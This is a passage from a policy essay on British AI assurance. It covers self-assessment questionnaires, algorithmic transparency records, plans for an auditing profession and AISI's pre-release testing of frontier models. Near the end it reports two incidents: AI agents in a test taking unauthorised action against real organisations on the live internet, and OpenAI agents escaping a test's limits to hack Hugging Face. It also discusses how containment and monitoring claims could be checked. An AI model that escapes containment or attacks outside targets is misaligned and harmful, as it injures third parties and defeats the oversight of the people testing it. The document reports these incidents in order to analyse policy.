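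The draft was a self-assessment questionnaire for any organisation that developed or used AI. It condensed ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's AI Act and the risk management framework of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its questions covered topics such as AI policies, risk, fairness, bias and data protection. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it covered how organisations managed AI rather than individual products. DSIT planned to turn it into an interactive tool, loosely modelled on one that prepares firms for Cyber Essentials, and to add recommendations for improvement.

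DSIT also considered requiring companies that sold AI to the government to complete the questionnaire. They would have had to show a baseline of responsible management before they could win a government contract.

The consultation drew 65 responses, which DSIT's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2026) summarises. Most respondents liked the draft, and an overwhelming majority thought a purchasing requirement would give companies a strong incentive to manage AI well. They also raised three problems.

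The questionnaire was the same for everyone. A shop that used a chatbot faced many of the same questions as the company that built it, and firms that bought their AI had to answer questions about training data they often could not see. Respondents suggested separate versions for firms of different sizes and roles.

Most respondents also accepted that a purchasing requirement could harm competition by burdening small firms, though many thought lighter requirements for small firms or small contracts would reduce the harm.

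Finally, respondents said that somebody would have to audit the answers, which may be the most serious of the three problems. The basic level of Cyber Essentials also relies on self-assessment, but an assessor reviews the answers, and a statement about updates is either true or false. A statement that a company has taken suitable steps against bias can be judged true or false only if somebody first defines "suitable". With a contract at stake and no auditor, nearly every bidder would have rated itself highly.

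In February 2026 DSIT announced that it would not publish the tool or require it in government purchasing. It planned simpler guidance for small firms that use AI, but gave no date. DSIT could have written the separate versions that respondents asked for, so its decision probably reflects doubts about using a single questionnaire for AI management. Nobody knows whether the tool would have worked, because no company ever had to use it.

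### Public bodies that must describe their algorithms

The fourth scheme applies to the government itself. In 2020, when the pandemic stopped school exams, an algorithm estimated pupils' grades in a way that favoured private schools, and a public outcry followed. In November 2021, the government published the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard so people could find out about such tools before they caused a scandal.

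The standard covers tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions that affect them. A public body fills in a template for each tool and publishes it in a central collection. The first part is a plain summary for the public and the second gives details for experts, according to Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*. Computer Weekly's *Latest list of AI in government decision-making published* reports that records describe the data behind a model, the technology it uses and how officials manage the risks.

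For its first few years the standard had little effect. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that public bodies had published only 33 records by that January, and warned that slow progress on transparency was putting public trust at risk. During 2025 publication became compulsory for central government departments and arm's-length bodies, which are public organisations with some independence from ministers. The government also promised that by the end of the year departments would publish records for every relevant tool they had identified by March 2025.

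It kept that promise, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's website, and by April 2026 the collection held 125 records. Public bodies published fewer than one record a month until January 2025 and about six a month after that. Departments also started using more AI in this period, but the sevenfold increase is hard to explain without the new duty and the deadline.

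The promise left out arm's-length bodies and relied on each department's own list of its tools. If a department overlooked an algorithm, the public would have no way of knowing that a record was missing. New York's students had the same problem when they looked for bias audits on employers' websites. An auditor with access to departments' contracts and spending could look for tools that should have a record.

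The housing council does not have to publish anything, because the duty does not cover local government. Even if it did, the council could comply by publishing an honest description of unfair software, because the standard does not require software to be fair. The standard would still be useful, because journalists, researchers and applicants' lawyers would know that the software existed, who supplied it and what the council said it did. A candidate can usually learn less than that about a British employer's hiring software.

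### What goes with uptake

Cyber Essentials and the transparency standard spread furthest among organisations that government could compel to adopt them. Government buyers required suppliers to hold the Cyber Essentials certificate, and central government ordered its departments to publish transparency records. Firms that sell security support the AI security code, but few customers demand that developers follow it. AI Management Essentials lost its best chance of mandatory use when DSIT dropped the purchasing requirement.

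Four schemes are too few to prove that demand is the main cause, but the timing of the transparency records supports this view. So does the 35% of organisations that first sought Cyber Essentials because of a government contract. A narrow subject and settled controls seem to matter mostly because they make a standard practical to demand. A purchasing officer who knows nothing about security can ask for a certificate and check its date, but could not judge 50 answers about AI management. If two officers judged those answers differently, a losing bidder could reasonably complain.

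The drawback is that governments will find it easiest to spread standards on subjects where people already agree. When respondents asked DSIT to include ethics, bias and safety in the AI security code, it refused because these were outside the code's scope. That kept the code short enough to become a European Standard within a year. It also means neither Cyber Essentials nor EN 304 223 helps a council find out whether its housing software is fair.

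The government could try the same method on a small part of that problem. It could write one fixed procedure for reporting how a system's scores and errors differ between groups, pay for independent repeat checks on a sample of the reports, and require the procedure in public contracts for software that ranks people. Councils could then compare vendors' figures, even without an agreed limit on the differences.

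## The 2025 roadmap and the attempt to build an assurance profession

By autumn 2025 British officials had written standards for cyber security, AI security and public bodies' algorithms, but a council hiring an AI auditor still had no reliable way to tell a good one from a bad one. DSIT's September 2025 roadmap proposed to solve this by turning AI assurance into a profession, with voluntary membership, a code of ethics, an agreed set of skills and eventually a register of qualified people.

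### Counting the auditors

The roadmap relies on market research that DSIT published in November 2024. The consultancy Frontier Economics estimated the size of the industry, and other contractors surveyed 1,347 business leaders, interviewed 30 and ran focus groups with 35 members of the public. DSIT reported that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in Britain. Together they employed 12,572 people and added £1.01 billion of value to the economy. (Value added is roughly what a firm's sales are worth, minus the goods and services it buys in.)

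The total combines four groups of firms.

| Group | Firms |
|---|---|
| AI developers that also supply assurance | 225 |
| Diversified firms, which sell other things too | 182 |
| Specialised AI assurance companies | 84 |
| In-house adopters | 33 |

The £1.01 billion does not measure independent checking, because the largest group of suppliers makes AI. The 84 specialists contributed only £0.36 billion of the total. Many suppliers also sell advice, training or software tools, so even a specialist may never have audited another company's system.

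A government study in 2023 had found only 17 specialists, and DSIT took the rise to 84 as a sign of rapid growth. Some of the increase may come from a more thorough search, because consultants looking for assurance companies will probably find more of them than a general study of the AI industry. Other figures are also imprecise, such as London's share of the suppliers, which could be anywhere from 47% to 69%.

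The roadmap also gives a much smaller number, 161 "UK-based assurance firms", which it attributes to the same 2024 research. The most likely explanation is that 524 includes foreign firms with British customers, while 161 counts only firms based in Britain. But the roadmap does not explain the figure, and no combination of the four groups adds up to 161. The jobs and the £1.01 billion are for all 524 firms, so the average is 24 employees per firm, not the 78 that results from dividing the jobs by 161.

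### Why the forecast nearly tripled

In 2024 DSIT put the market's potential at £6.53 billion by 2035. A year later the roadmap raised this to over £18.8 billion.

According to Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market*, the lower figure assumes the market keeps growing at about the rate of the previous five years, even if many of its current problems persist. The higher figure assumes the government removes barriers to the use of AI in general, so that more companies use AI and have systems to check.

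The market was worth £1.01 billion in 2024. It would have to grow by about 18% a year for eleven years to reach £6.53 billion, and by about 30% a year to reach £18.8 billion. The roadmap does not show how officials arrived at the higher figure, so outsiders cannot judge whether it is realistic, and I would treat it as an ambition.

Supporters of the policy have mixed up the two forecasts. Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, wrote in 2024 that the market could pass £6.53 billion "if action is taken", although Frontier Economics thought it could reach that size with many of the barriers still in place. In June 2026 a director of the trade association techUK said the market could grow six-fold if barriers came down, but six-fold growth was the lower forecast, and the removal of barriers was a condition of the higher one. If the market can reach £6.53 billion without new policy, the government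 can claim credit only for growth beyond that.

Growth would not show that the audits were any good either, because superficial audits count towards value added just as careful ones do.

### The four barriers

DSIT thought that four problems held back outside auditors: quality, skills, access to information and innovation.

On quality, the UK government found that some certificates for AI assurance skills existed, but that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued them. It also cited research by the World Privacy Forum, an American research group, to say that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. DSIT had described the same research more carefully in 2024. It said the figure included tools that only mention such a measure, so 38% probably overstates a real problem.

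DSIT worked with the Alan Turing Institute to find out what AI auditors need to know. All of them need to understand risks, law and ethics, and to judge a system's effects on society. Those who examine policies also need skills in leadership and strategy, while those who test models need much deeper technical knowledge. ICAEW's *Where will AI assurance skills come from* quotes a contributor who said there is no university course for this. Assurance firms mostly train their own staff, because outside courses are expensive or teach little that an auditor can use.

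The innovation barrier concerns the most capable AI systems. New kinds of system need new tests, but investors have little reason to pay for them, and outside auditors rarely see how developers build their models.

Frontier Economics described the market's problems differently. It identified four causes, including "positive externalities", meaning benefits to people outside the contract, such as the housing applicants. It also listed incentives to use assurance among its five areas for policy. The roadmap contains plans for the supply of auditors but almost nothing to make companies hire them.

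### What an auditor needs to see

The roadmap lists five kinds of information that an auditor may need. For the housing software they might look like this.

| Information | In the housing example |
|---|---|
| What the system is supposed to do, and its limits | The council's allocation policy, and any households the software should not score |
| What goes in and what comes out | Ten years of past allocations, and the scores |
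| The algorithm and its parameters | The trained model itself |
| How people oversee and change it | A log of updates, with who approved each one |
| How the company manages it | Risk assessments and complaint records |

An auditor checking only the vendor's management could work mostly from documents. A bias audit needs at least the scores and applicants' details, and a full technical audit needs nearly everything.

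Vendors may withhold information from auditors because they fear that a rival will learn their methods or that applicants' medical letters will leak. Some have never kept the records the auditor wants. Others do not know what the auditor needs, and so may hand over too much.

A technical solution is to let the auditor test the system without getting a copy of the model or the data. AISI has piloted secure environments for this with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. The housing auditor could send a testing program to a locked computer that holds the model and the applicants' records, and get back only the agreed results, such as error rates for each ethnic group. This protects the records but limits the audit. If one group's error rate looked unusual, the auditor could not open a few files to find out why unless the vendor had agreed in advance.

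The roadmap proposed a milder remedy. A new consortium would work out which information each type of audit requires, as a basis for guidelines for companies that hire auditors. The government would "explore levers" to put the guidelines into practice later, but auditors would gain no right to see the information.

### People, methods or firms

DSIT considered three ways to raise the quality of audits.

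| What gets the mark | What it would mean for the housing audit | DSIT's main concern |
|---|---|---|
| A person | The auditor has passed an exam or joined a register | There are few courses or qualifications to build on |
| An audit process | The auditor's method of measuring bias meets a standard | Certification is slow and expensive, and could imply that experts agree when they do not |
| An assurance firm | UKAS has confirmed that the auditor's firm is competent and impartial | There are few standards to assess firms against, and their services differ too much |

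DSIT decided to start with qualifications for practitioners. Qualified staff would help a good firm stand out, and a recognised qualification would give newcomers a reason to train. BCS, the professional body for IT, had already called for a register. DSIT thought auditing could be the first specialism because it was more mature than the rest of the field.

The model was the UK Cyber Security Council, which has a set of specialisms and a common standard of competence and commitment for people who work in cyber security. An employer who knows little about the subject can use these to judge whether a job applicant is qualified. DSIT offered no evidence that the Council had made computers safer, though this would be hard to measure.

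DSIT's case against certifying audit processes is weaker than it looks. It cited a survey about the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, where approval takes six months to a year on average. But a certificate for an audit process would cover the auditor's method rather than the AI model. A wait that long would be a serious problem for certifying a model that its developer retrains every month, but a good method for comparing error rates between groups could last through dozens of versions of the model.

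### Is it right to start with people?

The best reason to do so is that some knowledge goes out of date more slowly than any particular test. An auditor who understands sampling will know that a result from 80 women is uncertain, whatever kind of model produced it. Dan Howl, BCS's head of policy, gave basic statistics and probability as examples of what AI assurance professionals should know. An exam could cover these subjects now, along with conflicts of interest and discrimination law, while researchers still argue about how to test language models.

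But DSIT's objection to certifying processes also partly applies to certifying people. An examiner cannot mark an answer about how to audit a chatbot until someone has decided what a good audit involves. The roadmap acknowledges that nobody yet knows exactly which skills assurance professionals need, and that setting up a regulated professional body now might be premature. Early exams would therefore have to test general knowledge, and a pass would give the council only limited evidence that the auditor could audit housing software.

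A good audit may also need more than one person. According to ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems*, even an audit of how a company manages AI requires a mixture of skills "not naturally present in one person". The housing audit might need a statistician, a lawyer and somebody who understands social housing. An assessment of the firm could show whether it had put the right people on the job, which a register of individuals would not.

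Competent auditors can still be dishonest. Gujarat's pollution auditors were licensed and knew how to measure smoke, but many made up their readings because the plants they audited were paying them.

A professional body can discourage this by expelling people, but only if expulsion costs them enough. Suppose, using invented figures, that an auditor can earn an extra £15,000 by signing a report that is too favourable, and has a 10% chance of being caught. If the register is voluntary and membership adds £8,000 a year to the auditor's income, expulsion costs £80,000 over ten years. The expected loss is therefore £8,000, which is less than the £15,000 the auditor gains by signing.

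If the law allowed only registered people to do the work, an expelled auditor would have to change career, losing £30,000 a year for ten years. With a 10% chance of being caught, the expected loss would be £30,000, and cheating would no longer pay. The voluntary register would also work if the body caught 20% of cheats, because the expected loss would then be £16,000. A voluntary profession can therefore deter cheating if it checks enough of its members' work. The roadmap proposed a code of ethics but no repeat checks.

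### No certificate for the product

The roadmap treated the certification of AI products as "beyond the scope of this work" and said that its plans would complement a certification scheme if one emerged. Leaving out certification makes the task much easier, because nobody has to decide how much bias is acceptable.

The exclusion also leaves out whether the housing software works, which is what the council most wants to know. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and researchers, says in its policy recommendations that assurance matters most at the level of systems. DSIT's own focus groups support this view, since participants did not want to read about audit methods and looked instead for shortcuts such as a familiar brand or a kitemark. A housing applicant could see a mark on the council's website, but will never see the auditor's professional registration.

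Private companies already sell something close to a product check. BSI, for example, tests whether an AI system's algorithms, models and data perform as intended. It uses an ISO document to standardise how it measures bias, and DSIT suggested that a future certificate could confirm that an audit process follows that document. The council would then know that the auditor had measured bias consistently, but it would still have to decide whether the result was good enough.

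### What was promised in 2021

CDEI's 2021 plan had left open how to recognise a competent AI auditor, and the roadmap returned to that question. CDEI had promised a forum and leaned towards accrediting certification schemes, whereas DSIT promised a consortium and preferred to begin with individuals. Four years after CDEI's plan, the government was still planning to bring the relevant organisations together.

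The later dates slipped too. In November 2024 DSIT promised the roadmap by the end of that year, but it appeared eight months late. The consortium started nine months after the roadmap appeared. Its first outputs are due by about June 2027, six months after CDEI's target date for a thriving industry.

CDEI had also put demand first among its six priorities. The 2025 roadmap assumes that companies will buy more audits once they can trust the auditors. This may be partly true, but better-qualified auditors will not persuade a council to buy a bias audit if it has never considered one. In DSIT's survey, 98% of business leaders had heard of risk assessments, but only 62% had heard of bias audits and 35% had heard of red teaming.

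### The consortium

DSIT launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026, for an initial year. Emma McGuigan chairs it and BCS leads it. The other founding members, listed in BCS's announcement, are BSI, NPL, UKAS, the Chartered Quality Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society. Adam Leon Smith and the computer scientist Wendy Hall also belong, as independent experts.

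BCS sets out what the consortium should produce in its first year:

- a framework of the skills that AI assurance professionals need
- a voluntary code of ethics, with a process for registering people who follow it
- a statement of the information that different audits require
- recommendations on data standards, and on making British qualifications work abroad
- a longer-term plan for the profession, including whether it should use certificates or a register.

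BCS lists no finished work yet, which is not alarming because the consortium has a full year to deliver it. Judging by the list, though, a working profession is still far off. Even if everything arrives on time, in summer 2027 the council will be able to read a description of a good auditor but may not yet be able to look up someone who fits it.

The five questions can be answered only for the plan. The consortium writes the code and the skills framework. A professional body would presumably check people against them, but nobody has said who would check that body. Auditors or their employers would probably pay. Auditors who ignored the code could keep working.

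### The fund, the measurement centre and UKAS

The roadmap's main spending commitment was an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways to find and deal with the risks of highly capable AI. The first round was due to open in spring 2026, but it is unclear whether it did. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies, still described the fund in the present tense at the end of July.

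The sum is about 1% of the industry's value added in 2024. The Social Market Foundation, a think tank, had published a briefing proposing considerably more, with £10 million in seed funding and £50 million for prizes and other payments that depend on results. The advantage of prizes is that the government pays only if somebody builds a test that works. But officials must describe a good test before anyone has invented it, and small firms need money up front to develop one.

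NPL is contributing a Centre for AI Measurement, which it was still setting up when the consortium launched. Peter Thompson, NPL's chief executive, said that assurance needs ways of measuring AI that give consistent results and stand up to scrutiny. Measurement may matter more than anything else in the programme. If two laboratories test the same housing software and report error rates of 4% and 9%, the council can't use a code of ethics to decide which to believe. NPL could find out why the results differ. Perhaps one laboratory left out applications with missing information or defined errors differently. A standard could then set a rule for both to follow, and repeating the check would fairly test the auditor.

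UKAS has made the most visible progress. When the roadmap appeared, UKAS was still piloting the accreditation of certifiers of AI management systems. Two months later, BSI announced that it had become the first to gain accreditation. Accreditation was therefore working for one kind of certificate before the consortium existed, although DSIT had thought it not yet mature enough to fulfil its promise. DSIT had expected something like this, writing that management certificates might be the most practical option for firms in the near term.

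UKAS could move quickly because ISO had already published standards for companies and for those who certify them. No equivalent pair exists for bias audits of housing software. This suggests that the choice between people, processes and firms matters less than whether there is a standard that two assessors would apply in the same way.

### Who took over from DSIT

About six weeks after the consortium's launch, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the department that had set it up. According to the UK government's fact sheet, AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates other departments. The new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade took on science and innovation. Online safety and the Government Digital Service went to an enlarged culture department.

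The fact sheet does not mention AI assurance. Responsibility for it probably went to the Cabinet Office with the rest of AI strategy, but three of the consortium's members, BSI, NPL and UKAS, fit more naturally with the business department.

*Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) says the changes scattered technology policy across government. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, warned that the departments taking over DSIT's work may lack the capacity to give it enough attention (*Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*, Civil Service World, 2026). Assurance is especially easy to neglect because it has a small budget and no law behind it, and few voters would notice if the consortium stopped meeting.

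There are also reasons for optimism. Kanishka Narayan, the minister who launched the consortium, kept responsibility for AI and became the first AI minister to attend cabinet, according to Stanciuc's *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* (2026). The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced that the prime minister had also set up an AI taskforce under Lord Vallance. An official who wants every department to check its AI is more likely to succeed from the Cabinet Office than from a smaller ministry.

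The Cabinet Office also leads on the use of AI across the civil service, so it could make assurance a condition of the government's own AI projects. DSIT had considered making its questionnaire on AI management such a condition, but dropped the idea. The real test will be whether anyone funds the consortium for a second year when its first ends in June 2027.

### A voluntary code

Critics can fairly doubt that a voluntary code will change much, because careful auditors already behave well and the rest will either not sign it or sign it and ignore it.

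The public seems to want something stronger than a voluntary register. In a YouGov poll of over 2,000 adults, reported by the Engineering Council, 82% thought that IT professionals in high-impact AI roles should be registered and held to independent standards. For IT work that affects the public, 85% thought registration should be compulsory, as it is for doctors. BCS used the results to argue for registration, and the question didn't mention costs, so actual support may be lower.

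A defender could reply that a compulsory register would do harm at this stage. If the law required an exam before anyone knew what it should test, the first examiners' opinions would decide who could work. Joy Buolamwini, who exposed bias in commercial AI services as a university researcher, might have needed a licence to do so. A voluntary code also makes it easier for the profession to correct its mistakes.

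I find this convincing for the first few years. But the government has not said what would lead it to go further. It could, for instance, commit now to considering compulsory registration for high-risk audits if fewer than half of the people doing them have joined by 2029.

### The weight of industry

BCS had called for a register before the roadmap appeared. It later wrote in its analysis of the document that its recommendations "feature throughout the Roadmap", and it now leads the group that will design the register. If BCS runs the register, it could gain members and fees. BSI and UKAS would also benefit from more certification and accreditation.

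AI companies can also influence the consortium's work through techUK, which leads its industry advisory group and has many of them as members. In *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), techUK describes its job as making sure that the voice of companies that build, buy and use AI is "embedded throughout the process". Auditors will judge these companies, which may therefore prefer guidelines under which auditors ask little of them.

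The usual reply is that a professional body understands registers, but only AI companies can explain what information they keep and what it would cost to share it. The companies also advise the consortium rather than sitting among its core members, which include the Ada Lovelace Institute.

The core group includes no regulator, trade union or consumer organisation, although some may be among its observers. A tenants' group would probably ask questions about the housing audit that a software company would not, such as whether applicants get to see the results. Adding two or three such members would take very little effort. The government should also let a body other than BCS choose who runs the register.

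### Demand without a legal duty

The Ada Lovelace Institute gave the best reply to the objection that few companies will buy audits they do not need. According to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*, the institute argued that companies may choose assurance to protect their reputation, win customers' trust and show investors that they have reduced the risk of an expensive failure.

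This works for a famous bank, whose failures reach the newspapers, but much less well for the housing vendor, which few people have heard of and whose mistakes look like ordinary bad luck to applicants. DSIT's research found that most buyers of assurance wanted to protect their reputation, so faults that nobody notices are likely to go unchecked. Demand is a problem even in defence, where mistakes can be deadly. techUK's *Growing the UK’s AI assurance market in defence and security* (2026), a guest article about a study of that market, says that several factors limit both supply and demand.

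When DSIT published its market research in November 2024, the government still intended to pass a law on the most powerful AI systems. The law might have created some demand for assurance, but the government later shelved the bill. The Social Market Foundation's briefing had proposed a three-year plan for introducing mandatory assurance standards, coordinated with the European Union and the United States.

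A broad legal duty would be risky while there are so few specialists, but the shortage is a weaker argument against a narrow duty. If 300 councils each had to buy one annual audit of software that ranks people for services, and a team of three could do ten audits a year, 90 qualified auditors would be enough. The industry already employs about 12,500 people. The councils would need extra money for the audits, and without it they might choose the cheapest ones.

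### Auditors with no right of access

An auditor who is denied access to the data can either turn down the work and lose the fee or do a weaker audit. Guidelines will do little to change this. New York's auditors had trouble getting data even though the law required the audits.

One reply is that the client can solve the problem by contract. A vendor that wants a favourable report has to open its files, and a council could refuse to buy software unless its auditor gets access. A legal right for any auditor to inspect any AI company would also be dangerous, because auditors can leak or steal secrets, or have poor security.

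This is a good argument for limiting the right to qualified auditors and particular systems, and a register would help to define who qualifies. In the meantime, the consortium could use the code of ethics to help auditors without any new law. A financial auditor who cannot get enough evidence has to say so in the audit report and may decline to give an opinion. The code could require AI auditors to list the information they asked for and did not receive. The housing council would then learn that the vendor had withheld its training data, which may be as useful as the audit itself.

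### Singapore's pilot

Singapore began with practical testing, while the British consortium is trying to describe good practice first. In February 2025 Singapore's AI Verify Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired assurance providers with organisations already using generative AI. The providers tested real applications, and the organisers planned to turn what they learned into shared norms for testing.

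A weakness of the Singaporean approach is that volunteers are likely to choose applications they are proud of, and a tester invited by a company has a reason to soften its criticism. But the approach produces examples of actual audits, which anyone writing a skills framework badly needs.

The government could use a small part of the £11 million fund to pay five audit firms to test the same housing software separately, with the same access, and publish all five reports. The roadmap allowed the fund to support pilots alongside new uses of AI. If the firms found the same faults, NPL and BSI could start to write the firms' method into a standard. If they disagreed, the consortium would have a much better idea of what auditors need to learn.

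## Frontier models: state testing, company auditors and the call for a regulator

The British government also employs its own testers, at the AI Security Institute (AISI). They test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell these models to hospitals, banks and councils, often inside other products. No British law requires developers to give AISI their models, and for 17 days in autumn 2026 the White House persuaded American companies to withhold new ones.

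### How AISI tests a model

AISI opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It now has more than 100 technical specialists, according to Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament by the AI minister. A test before release usually goes like this:

1. The developer agrees to give AISI access to a new model.
2. AISI's staff set the model tasks that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, such as breaking into a simulated computer network, and record how far it gets.
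3. They also test the safeguards that should make the model refuse such tasks.
4. AISI tells the developer what it found. The developer decides what to fix and when to release the model.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what a model can do under deliberately permissive conditions. Testers give the model access to the open internet and switch off some safety filters, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. They want to know how much harm the model could do if its safeguards failed.

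*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release and with recruiting top technical staff at below private-sector salaries. This recruitment partly answers the objection that governments cannot hire people who understand AI.

AISI also gives away Inspect, the software it built for running tests, and several other national institutes use it. This makes it much easier for a second team to repeat a test than to repeat most audits of housing software.

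### What a test can show

A test is much stronger evidence when it finds a fault than when it finds nothing. An accident at AISI in July 2026 shows how a few runs could miss a fault. AISI had run one cyber security challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs (about 8%) an AI agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

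122 runs were enough to detect behaviour this common. But if a model did something similar in only one run in 1,000, AISI would have an 89% chance of missing it in 122 runs. If customers gave that model a million such tasks a day, it would misbehave about 1,000 times a day.

A model's failure to complete a dangerous task is also weak evidence of safety, because someone with more time or better tools might get further with the same model. And the developer can change the model after the test.

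To its credit, AISI published its own account of the accident a week later. But if a private laboratory's experiment had reached outsiders, most people would want somebody else to investigate. UKAS inspects the testing methods of accredited laboratories, but AISI, which answers to ministers, does not appear to have an outside inspector for its own.

### Why AISI does not certify models

A certificate needs a pass mark, but nobody has decided how much help with a cyber attack a model may give before it is too dangerous to sell. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), notes that people still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

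When the government launched the institute, it said the institute's tests would not designate any model as safe. I think this was wise, because customers would probably read an AISI badge as a promise about the whole model, when AISI had tested only for a few dangerous abilities. A model could pass those tests and still write less favourably about people with certain names.

AISI is not a regulator either. It cannot demand access to a model, order a change or delay a release. A developer can therefore show AISI an unfinished model and talk frankly about its faults without giving evidence to a body that could fine the company, but the company can also refuse AISI's requests.

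At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading companies agreed to let governments test models before release. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, a committee of MPs found the following year that the AI Safety Institute had been unable to get some developers' models for these tests. The MPs called on the next government to name any developer that had refused.

### The bill that would have compelled testing

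In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, and the new government repeated the promise in the King's Speech that July. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then science secretary, said legislation would turn the voluntary testing agreements into legal duties. The Guardian later described the planned bill as short and narrow. It would have required companies to hand over large models for AISI to test.

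Ministers first delayed the bill to align with the new Trump administration and because they worried that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June 2025 the Guardian reported that they now wanted a much larger bill, which would also cover copyright and take at least another year. The government has introduced neither bill. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), one peer complained that ministers were legislating on cyber security but had "hesitated" on AI safety, which the peer attributed to fear of impeding growth.

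Putting a testing duty and copyright in the same bill was probably a mistake. The testing duty would have affected a handful of companies, several of which already cooperated. Copyright set musicians, publishers and film-makers against the whole technology industry, so a bill covering both could progress only as quickly as the copyright dispute.

### Seventeen days

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies finished their own reviews. The White House wanted to ensure that American systems were secure before companies shared them with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes another reason, "because they're American companies".

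*США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a summary of the British and American coverage in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that the companies did not object and that Anthropic limited AISI's access to its new Claude Mythos 5.1. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI. The White House may therefore not have been the only obstacle.

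British ministers and officials lobbied the companies and the US government, including at a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted in Scotland. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its decision (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The next day Narayan told Parliament that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. Narayan named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon in the statement.

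Britain had only goodwill to bargain with. Ministers had delayed the testing bill partly to please Washington, but this did not protect AISI's access. A government can reasonably want to examine a dangerous model before a foreign government does. A defender of voluntary access could also say that the system worked, since diplomacy solved the problem in under three weeks, but a developer can release a model in less than 17 days.

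The law would probably have helped, though less than its supporters might hope. Because the White House only made a request, companies with a legal duty to British testers would have had a good reason to decline. If the White House had issued an order, they would have had to choose between breaking American law and staying out of the British market. Most would presumably have stayed out, at least for a while.

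Keeping a model out of Britain would also do little to protect British hospitals from a criminal who used it abroad. For cyber attacks, much of the value of early access is the warning it gives defenders. They lose that warning when access is refused, even if the model never goes on sale in Britain.

### Ten gaps

Parliament had started to lose patience before the access dispute. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science and technology committee, asked Narayan about a July incident in which several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. She asked whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were enough.

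The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took up the same question in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), which suggested asking the four companies whether safety testing before release should be a legal requirement. According to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), on 13 October it heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then put their evidence to representatives of the companies, and then questioned AISI.

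The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its conclusions in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November. It praised AISI's work but found that Britain had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. It listed ten gaps, paraphrased below.

| Gap | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Acceptable harms and risk thresholds | A public decision on how much danger is too much |
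| Access to models | A legal power to obtain a model for testing |
| Independent verification | Someone other than the developer to check its safety claims |
| Internal use, training and containment | Rules for models that a company has not yet released |
| Evidence before release | A duty to show that a model is safe enough to sell |
| Incident reports | A duty to tell the authorities when something goes wrong |
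| Power to stop | Authority to restrict or halt a model's use |
| Irreversible release | Extra safeguards for models that nobody can recall |
| Liability and redress | An adequate route to compensation for people who are harmed |
| Whistleblowers | Enough protection for staff who report dangers |

The gap on irreversible release mostly concerns open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download and run. The committee noted that Chinese companies are producing more of them. If a tester finds a serious fault in a chatbot that runs on its maker's computers, the maker can switch it off. If the fault is in an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, the developer can't withdraw their copies.

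The missing thresholds weaken several of the other remedies. Suppose AISI had a legal right to access every new model and found that one could carry out six of the ten stages of a simulated attack. The developer might think its safeguards were enough, and AISI might disagree. Without an agreed limit, a decision to stop the model would rest on opinion, and the developer would challenge it in court on that ground.

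The committee wrote that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. Hadfield and Clark made a similar argument about bias, and it is at least as strong here, because an attack on a water company would harm people who had never used the model. But ministers need expert advice to set a sensible limit, and for now much of the expertise is in the AI companies.

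### Checking claims as well as models

The gap in independent verification extends to developers' claims about their own practices. A developer might claim that it monitors its agents, that its model would be hard to steal, or that senior staff reviewed the safety tests before a release. AISI could test the model for a month and learn almost nothing about whether these claims are true. A reviewer would need records, interviews and probably a site visit to check them.

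This matters most before a model is released. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a check at the point of sale would have come too late. The more companies use models internally, the less a test before public release can cover.

The government is interested in a technical version of the same idea. Narayan told Parliament that Britain would explore how its expertise in computer hardware could help outsiders verify claims about how companies develop and run AI. For example, a device in a data centre might record how much computing power a company used to train a model, without revealing the model itself. This could be very useful for an international agreement, since countries would not have to trust each other's companies. It would not help much in verifying claims about management, such as whether managers take warnings seriously.

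### Should AISI become the regulator?

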